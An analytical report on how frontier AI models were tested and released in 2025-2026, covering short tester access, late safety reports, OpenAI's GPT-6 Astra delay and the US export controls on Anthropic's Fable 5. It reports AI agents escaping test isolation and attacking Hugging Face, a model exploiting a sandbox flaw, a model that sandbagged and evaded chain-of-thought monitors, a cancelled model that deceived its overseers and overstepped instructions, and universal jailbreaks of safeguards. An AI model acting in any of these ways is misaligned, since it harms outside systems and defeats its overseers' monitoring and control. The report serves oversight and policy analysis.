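The complaints of April 2025 came up again in July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also struggled with the rising cost of tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, had received a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the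 Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows and limited connections to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. A tester who complains publicly about a three-day window risks getting no access to the next model. Testers therefore have a reason to accept poor terms, and their public silence is weak evidence that the terms were adequate.

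In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests. The previous model, Mythos 5, was responsible for 17 of them. In one case, an agent attempted to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project outside the test. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards.

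The public evidence doesn't establish that this was punishment for an embarrassing finding. Anthropic accepted that failures in its model's behaviour and in security controls had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened containment. It had also limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but that can't fully explain the decision, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

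Even testers with good access may need the company's approval to publish. METR worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under confidentiality agreements that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve its reports. METR understood this as a check for confidential material only, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. It supports the arrangement as a way to try out independent testing. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

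## Releases without a finished outside check or a published report

In five releases from 2025 and 2026, part of the evidence was missing on launch day: a safety report, results for a stronger version, a check on a repair, or a test by an outside body that usually took part.

| Model | Launch | Missing on launch day | What there was instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | A published safety report | A short report on 16 April, 22 days later |
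| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | A published safety report | A report on 20 August, 42 days later |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Published safety results for the Pro version | A system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | The UK institute's check of the repaired safeguards | Checks that OpenAI arranged itself |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026 | A test by the UK institute, according to press reports | Anthropic's own tests and those of other outsiders |

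### Reports that followed the launch

Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the product side of Gemini, said in early April 2025 that Google released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and that it would publish a model card once Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model's safety.

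This argument has some merit, because a report on a model that is still changing may soon be out of date. But Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users of its app within a week, so the release was not very limited. If Google had waited until general availability on 17 June to publish a report, as it had planned, the public would have gone 84 days without one. It published a report on 16 April, but outside experts complained that it was sparse.

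Google later expanded the report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared a version from June with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Google met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria on any single test, even counting those it met only partly. The highest counts for a single test of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were 11 of 20 and 11 of 23.

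Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the experts answered a harder version of one test. A reader who saw only the Gemini scores would not have guessed that the model was at expert level, though the comparison doesn't show that it was dangerous. Google had the data to make this comparison before launch, so publishing earlier would have informed outsiders more than it would have informed Google.

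In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise. Google and 15 other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to be open about how they assess risk and involve outsiders. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so the parliamentarians had a stronger case that Google had broken the spirit of the promise than that it had broken the wording. They wrote five months after the launch, so they could influence only later releases.

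xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed the same commitments and took longer. It launched Grok 4 a day after its chatbot had praised Hitler in posts on X. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic also criticised the missing report. Both worked for competitors, though Marks conceded that his own company's practices had problems too. The nearest thing to an explanation came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. For six weeks the public had no results to set beside his word.

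Users soon found a different fault. When asked for its opinion on a contentious subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views and answered accordingly. xAI changed the model's instructions to fix this within a week of the launch. A few dozen test questions could have revealed the problem beforehand, and the fix was quick enough that xAI could have made it without delaying the release. Publishing a report on time would have helped only if having to write it had led xAI to run such tests.

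### Whether late publication is the same fault as late testing

A company that tests a model in good time but publishes the results six weeks after launch had those results when it made its decision. Its fault is that it kept everyone else waiting for them. If a company tests too late, its report will have had little influence on the launch, even if the report is full, honest and published on launch day.

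When a company publishes its report late, outsiders have less chance to correct its reading of its own results. OpenAI published its report on o3 on 16 April 2025, the day it launched the model. It had tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on a multiple-choice version of a virology test. Both scored 59%, so the new model looked no better than the old one. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct option. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. The correction came after the release, but it would have come even later if OpenAI had held back the report.

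Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer finished its tests late or only published the results late. During the 42 days without a Grok 4 report, xAI might have been polishing finished results or still running tests, and its adviser's remark was the only public evidence for the first possibility. It would help if developers stated how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, which is one of the items in STREAM. A developer that reports late also knows how the launch went, and can give more space to the risks that did not materialise.

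Requiring companies to publish a report at launch, as California now does for large developers, can improve testing indirectly, because a company has to run tests before it can report the results. The requirement could also encourage reports that tell readers little, like Google's first attempt.

### A stronger version without results of its own

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, but the system card covered only Thinking. Pro costs much more and takes longer to answer. It is probably the same underlying model with added software that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best.

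Two safety researchers objected that OpenAI had published no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro, which they said was likely the best model in the world at several tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and organising cyberattacks. They noticed the problem by accident when, while testing another model, they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The scores were unexpectedly high, and OpenAI had published nothing to check them against. The researchers estimated that Pro had been the best model at biology with possible military uses for about two months, from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

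They did not think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because OpenAI's filters also apply to Pro, but they worried that people who track AI risk were relying on the scores of a weaker system. They withdrew their claim that the practice was new after readers pointed out that it went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that others had objected then.

OpenAI had explained its reasoning for those earlier releases. It referred users of o3-pro to the o3 card because both used the same underlying model. In its GPT-5 card, it called the results for the ordinary reasoning version "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. This reasoning is consistent with the elicitation rules in its Preparedness Framework. If staff followed those rules when testing the base model, they have already covered anything that OpenAI itself adds to it.

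That works only if the tests used about as much computing power as Pro does. Suppose the base model solves a task in 30% of attempts, and Pro makes eight independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. How much the user benefits depends on whether the software can recognise the successful attempt. That is often easy in hacking, where the attack either works or doesn't, and harder for advice on a laboratory procedure. Testing with one attempt per task could therefore badly underestimate Pro's hacking ability, while allowing eight and counting any success would overestimate it slightly.

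OpenAI itself has acknowledged the proxy's limits. It ran its biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because the base model was near the High threshold in biology and more computing power could raise some scores. For GPT-5.4, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had tested the Pro version without publishing the results or had decided that there was no need to test it. When o3-pro came out, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, wrote that if the company thought a full assessment was a poor use of time, "they should just say that".

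Test results for Pro would probably not have stopped the release. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology as a precaution. If it did so again with GPT-5.4, a somewhat higher score for Pro would have left the model in the same category with the same safeguards. Only a score suggesting that Pro had reached the Critical threshold would have mattered. But delaying Pro would have caused unusually little disruption, since OpenAI could have launched Thinking on the planned day and released Pro a week or two later. Even a small chance of a surprising result could therefore have justified the tests.

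### A repair the outside tester could not check

OpenAI knew GPT-5.5 was very good at hacking and relied on safeguards to make a public release acceptable. It trained the model to refuse worrying requests from ordinary users but allowed more to people it had vetted. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) contrasts this release with Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos, a model of similar or slightly greater ability, from the general public.

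Before the launch, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past these safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration fault kept the institute from properly testing whether the final version worked. OpenAI released the model without that check.

OpenAI did have other evidence. It said that outside red-teamers it had engaged had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. This is good evidence that OpenAI had blocked the jailbreaks people had already found, but weaker evidence that it would block new ones, which attackers will look for when the old ones fail.

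To show convincingly that the repair worked, the institute's second test would have needed more than another six hours. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert attacking the original safeguards finds a way through after six hours on average, with the same chance of success in each hour. Even if the repair had achieved nothing, a second six-hour session would end without success about 37% of the time. Eighteen hours without success would be more persuasive, because that would happen only about 5% of the time with an ineffective repair. Three experts working separately could put in those hours in a day.

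Of the checks missing from these five releases, this one was the most likely to have changed the release. The danger was known, the safeguards were the main barrier against it, and OpenAI had just shown that it would act on the institute's findings. If the experts had broken through the safeguards again, OpenAI could have postponed the launch by a few days, started with vetted users only, or refused a wider range of cybersecurity requests until it had a better fix, all without cancelling the model.

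Transformer accepts that the repair may have been sound, and notes that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, so one jailbreak would not remove every protection. It objects that the public has to take OpenAI's word that the repair worked, and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute anyway. A short extension with a fixed end would have met the concern a developer might raise, that waiting for every outside tester to finish would let any technical problem hold up a launch. The fault here also affected a test that OpenAI had good reason to want.

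Testing stopped before anyone independent had examined the version that customers would use. The failed check was public knowledge around the time of the launch, so this was not a case of late publication either, and readers could discount OpenAI's assurances.

### Mythos 5.1 without the UK institute

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released to the general public on the same day, but Anthropic relaxes the safeguards in some fields for vetted users of Mythos. A serious problem in the underlying model would therefore have mattered to Fable's users too.

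Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic did not directly explain why. In its launch announcement, it said it was working with the US government to extend access beyond the first US organisations to partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

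A fuller explanation emerged three weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, says the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

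If the official was right, the US government made the decision on Mythos 5.1 at least in part. But British testers had recently worked on other American models. Quartz (2026) reports that they took part in testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before those models launched in June. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week Mythos 5.1 came out. Both tests could have happened under a rule that the US goes first, provided that American officials had finished in time. Under such a rule, a slow US review would leave the British with no time to test before launch, even if nobody meant to exclude them.

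Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, which is more than 200 pages long, on launch day. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but the card also describes outside work, including further tests of Anthropic's cyber safeguards. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for ten working days. It ran three sets of tasks related to AI research, but based its judgement mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than any public model, but unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Another outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

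METR was examining whether the model could speed up AI research, so its work did not replace the missing British test. The UK institute's recent findings concerned how a model behaves in hacking exercises. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of those exercises, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The earlier tests had already affected Anthropic's assessment of the new model. In the system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain, but it still released the model. Anthropic also ran its own simulations. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that these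 figures do not predict how the model behaves in real use.

So a British test that only found the same behaviour again, in a milder form, would probably not have stopped the launch. It would also have been a different test, because the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber evaluations. The test would more likely have led to changes in the safeguards. Anthropic has said that it changed its safeguards after earlier work by government testers, who had received models at several stages of development and details of the safeguards.

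On launch day, Anthropic let vetted users get relaxed safeguards for the life sciences, while access with relaxed cyber safeguards was to follow "in the near future". A British cyber test in September could still have informed the release of that cyber access.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the White House request also covered these models. On 11 October, 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Telegraph reported that the administration would again let American developers give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore share their next models with the institute before release, but they are not required to.

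## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: a delayed release and a cancelled one

Few of the tests described so far changed a launch date, but OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after tests in August 2026 suggested that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. In September the company cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding it too deceptive and too prone to go beyond its instructions.

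### The Hugging Face incident

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests could show their full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

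Most of the activity came from a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Astra was not involved, but the incident affected its timetable. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training.

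### Four weeks from warning to launch

OpenAI was testing Astra in early August. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

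| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI reveals the two-week training pause; its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
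| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI again pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

The launch came 27 days after the warning, or 20 working days by the method used earlier for outside testers. That equals the minimum in the EU's code of practice, but here the developer also needed the time for its own tests and repairs.

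The finding itself probably delayed the launch by less than that. OpenAI had given no public date for Astra, so there is no original schedule to compare with. But OpenAI was still evaluating the model on 7 August and could hardly have launched it before then, so the finding could have delayed the launch by 27 days at most. The Hugging Face incident would have made some of the security work necessary anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", and links the two-week training pause to the incident rather than to Astra's test results.

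OpenAI had only preliminary evidence on 7 August and used the time that followed to test Astra further. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks. At first OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, and by 1 September it had assigned one for the first time.

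The company also accepted delays and extra computing, which it would have had little reason to do if its precautions were only for show. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and on 18 August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated increased the computing power needed for that work by about 20%. OpenAI wrote that the security work as a whole had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

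### Was the release ever in doubt?

On paper, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework prohibited the company from deploying Astra without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards had kept failing, OpenAI would have had to keep waiting or break its own policy.

In public, though, OpenAI treated the release as a matter of when and how. Its first statement said it was testing safeguards so that they would suit "a deployment of these capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some of the work but would eventually release the model. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. On 1 September, two days before the launch, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its judgement that the safeguards were good enough in the same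 document, which left outsiders little time to dispute either.

So the assessment changed the date and the terms of release, and probably not the intention to release. This resembles the case in the worked example where a developer answers an alarm by adding a filter. The added safeguards were substantial:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
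- In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, run without the usual cyber safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests. Astra never tried.
- OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with vetted defenders to follow.
- For customers as well as its own staff, it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

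OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Most of the results compare Astra with Sol, which is a weak standard for a more dangerous model. A model that can break into more systems must misbehave less often than its predecessor to keep the risk the same. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get at least one past the model's own refusals almost three times in five. Much therefore depended on the other safeguards.

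One of those safeguards had become less reliable. OpenAI reported on launch day that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the visible reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and that in its other tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. That is a fair reason to think the release was still acceptable. But OpenAI launched its first Critical model knowing about a weakness in a safeguard that it was extending to customers, and said it was still investigating.

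### The version OpenAI did not release

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra ahead of a planned October launch. OpenAI confirmed it the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back with them. She said OpenAI wanted its model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

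The model had done worse on both points than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model four weeks earlier. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the Journal's article, that the new version was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. The faults were more serious in a model meant for such work, because someone who leaves it to work alone for hours is less likely to notice when it oversteps or misreports what it did.

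In August OpenAI had responded to a bad result by adding safeguards, but in September it cancelled a release. The difference in the findings is a plausible explanation, though this is an inference. If a model is dangerous because of its skills, a developer can restrict who uses them and filter requests. If the model deceives the people supervising it, the developer has to rely more on monitors, and OpenAI had just found that a model of this class could sometimes evade them. OpenAI had also written that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

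Outsiders can't check how far short the model fell, because developers usually don't publish a system card with detailed results for a model they don't release. The public has only OpenAI's description of the faults, along with reports based on accounts from people who knew about the decision.

### What made it possible to stop

OpenAI's explanation is that the model failed to meet its standard. But a company also has to be willing to apply its standard, and several circumstances made that easier here. Any judgment of how much each one mattered is an inference from the timing and the incentives.

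The October launch was an internal plan, and most people learned of it from the news that OpenAI had dropped it. The company had no event to cancel and had not told customers to expect the model that month. It also had good models on sale already. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for six.

A company loses much less money by holding back a new model if it already has one to sell. In an invented example, a company earns 100 a month from its current model and would earn 120 from a new one. If a replacement will be ready in two months, cancelling the new model costs 2 × 20 = 40. A company with nothing else to sell would lose 2 × 120 = 240. OpenAI had used the same principle on a smaller scale in 2024, when it kept an earlier version of GPT-4o ready in case the final tests went badly.

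OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 came from that run, but either way OpenAI was giving up one version in a series and could apply what it had learned to the next.

Outside scrutiny probably made going ahead with the release riskier for OpenAI. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that by August, incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had caused widespread concern and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If OpenAI had released a model it knew was deceptive and that model had then caused another incident, the company's own test results would have been damaging evidence.

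OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release. Customers do not want an assistant that lies to them or acts without permission, so the company would have borne more of the harm itself than if a stranger had used its model for a cyberattack. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet in a limited way, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The cancellation came during that pause, which could have made an October launch difficult even with better test results. No public evidence connects the pause to the cancellation.

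The decision may still have been sincere. OpenAI gave up a stronger product in a very competitive market, when it could have tried to release the model with more monitoring or only to selected customers. But the case is weak evidence of what the company would do if it had promised customers a model on a certain date and had nothing comparable to sell them.

### Why release is too late for the first assessment

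Cancelling a release protects the public from harm caused by customers' use of a model, but not from harm the model causes while its developer is training or testing it, as in the Hugging Face incident. Tests before release could not have prevented that incident, because the research model mainly responsible was never going to be released.

As Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who studies scheming, had argued in July, release was no longer the barrier that mattered. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a scheming model as a new kind of insider threat, one that appears to help the people it works for while covertly acting against them. An insider already has access to a company's systems, so the danger from such a model starts when staff give it tools and permissions, usually well before any customer sees it.

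His organisation, Apollo Research, developed the argument on 29 September in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. Apollo objects that by then a misaligned model might already have started running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tampered with the training of its successor. Testers who see only the model also learn little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. A third problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

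OpenAI now accepts much of this. When it launched Astra, it listed a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its new measures, which means that staff cannot start using a model for ordinary work until the model passes this evaluation.

OpenAI described the process more fully in November. It now requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI tests for particular failures before internal use, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave, and tests how easy the model is to monitor. OpenAI thinks a barrier belongs before internal use because a model used internally can reach the internet, staff messages, the company's source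 code and the systems it runs on. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release.

A bad test result is also easier to act on at this point, because customers are not waiting for the model and the marketing has not begun. Holding the model back would still be a loss for the company, which has already paid for the training and may want the model's help with its research. That loss would probably grow once staff depended on the model for their daily work.

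However, the barrier would not have stopped the Hugging Face incident, because the test before internal use comes later. The danger arose from testing the model during research. Similarly, a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its setup. Starting the first assessment earlier therefore helps only if someone has first checked that the test environment is secure.

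For the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The incident of 20 September was an early test of these measures. The monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had said staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. This alert may have had a lower priority, but the delay shows that detecting a problem is not enough to stop it quickly. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

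The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed on 28 September would come earlier, during training. Ideally it would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. It has also called for governments and its rivals to agree on when development should slow or stop.

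Even after an early assessment, developers still have to test the final version, and tests miss problems that ordinary use reveals. In July OpenAI paused internal use of another model, built to work for long periods, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI then turned those failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. If OpenAI had released the model without using it internally first, customers would have found the faults. This is a good reason to follow the first assessment with a cautious, closely monitored period of internal use, but it is a poor reason to skip that assessment.

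OpenAI designs the blocking test, sets the pass mark and runs it, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model deserved to pass needs access well before launch. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its first agreements for such access, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded assessors work inside the developer instead of receiving a model at the end. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's four-month pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or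 whether the safeguards would detect it.

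## US government intervention in the releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6 Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but earlier in 2026 the US government had intervened in two other releases. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a short list of customers first. Both interventions came within four weeks after an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

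### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to PBS (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

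The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no minimum period for this access and no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

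The agencies had until 1 August. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, before there was a framework to follow.

### Three days on sale

Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with some safeguards relaxed, and the later 5.1 versions differ in the same way. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. If a Fable user asked for help with hacking, a classifier was meant to pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

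Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, though the UK institute had made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. At launch, the company warned that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It wanted to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

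Accounts differ on whether the government accepted the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the launch date several times and they had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic was claiming that the government had explicitly approved the launch, while officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

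| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
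| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline |
| 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks end in an impasse |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

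### What officials knew, and when

Amazon's researchers had been testing Fable since its release and found a way of prompting it that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned this on a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof" (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*).

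Officials learned of this particular jailbreak on 11 June, but they already knew that one was possible. Anthropic had publicly predicted jailbreaks, and one official complained that the company had known this and released the model anyway. That was an objection to the launch itself, and officials could have made it before 9 June.

Some of the administration's other worries predated the launch. It had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale. *White House's export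 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

An export control fits these older worries better than it fits the jailbreak, because it restricts foreigners, and an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. The government treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered allies, foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

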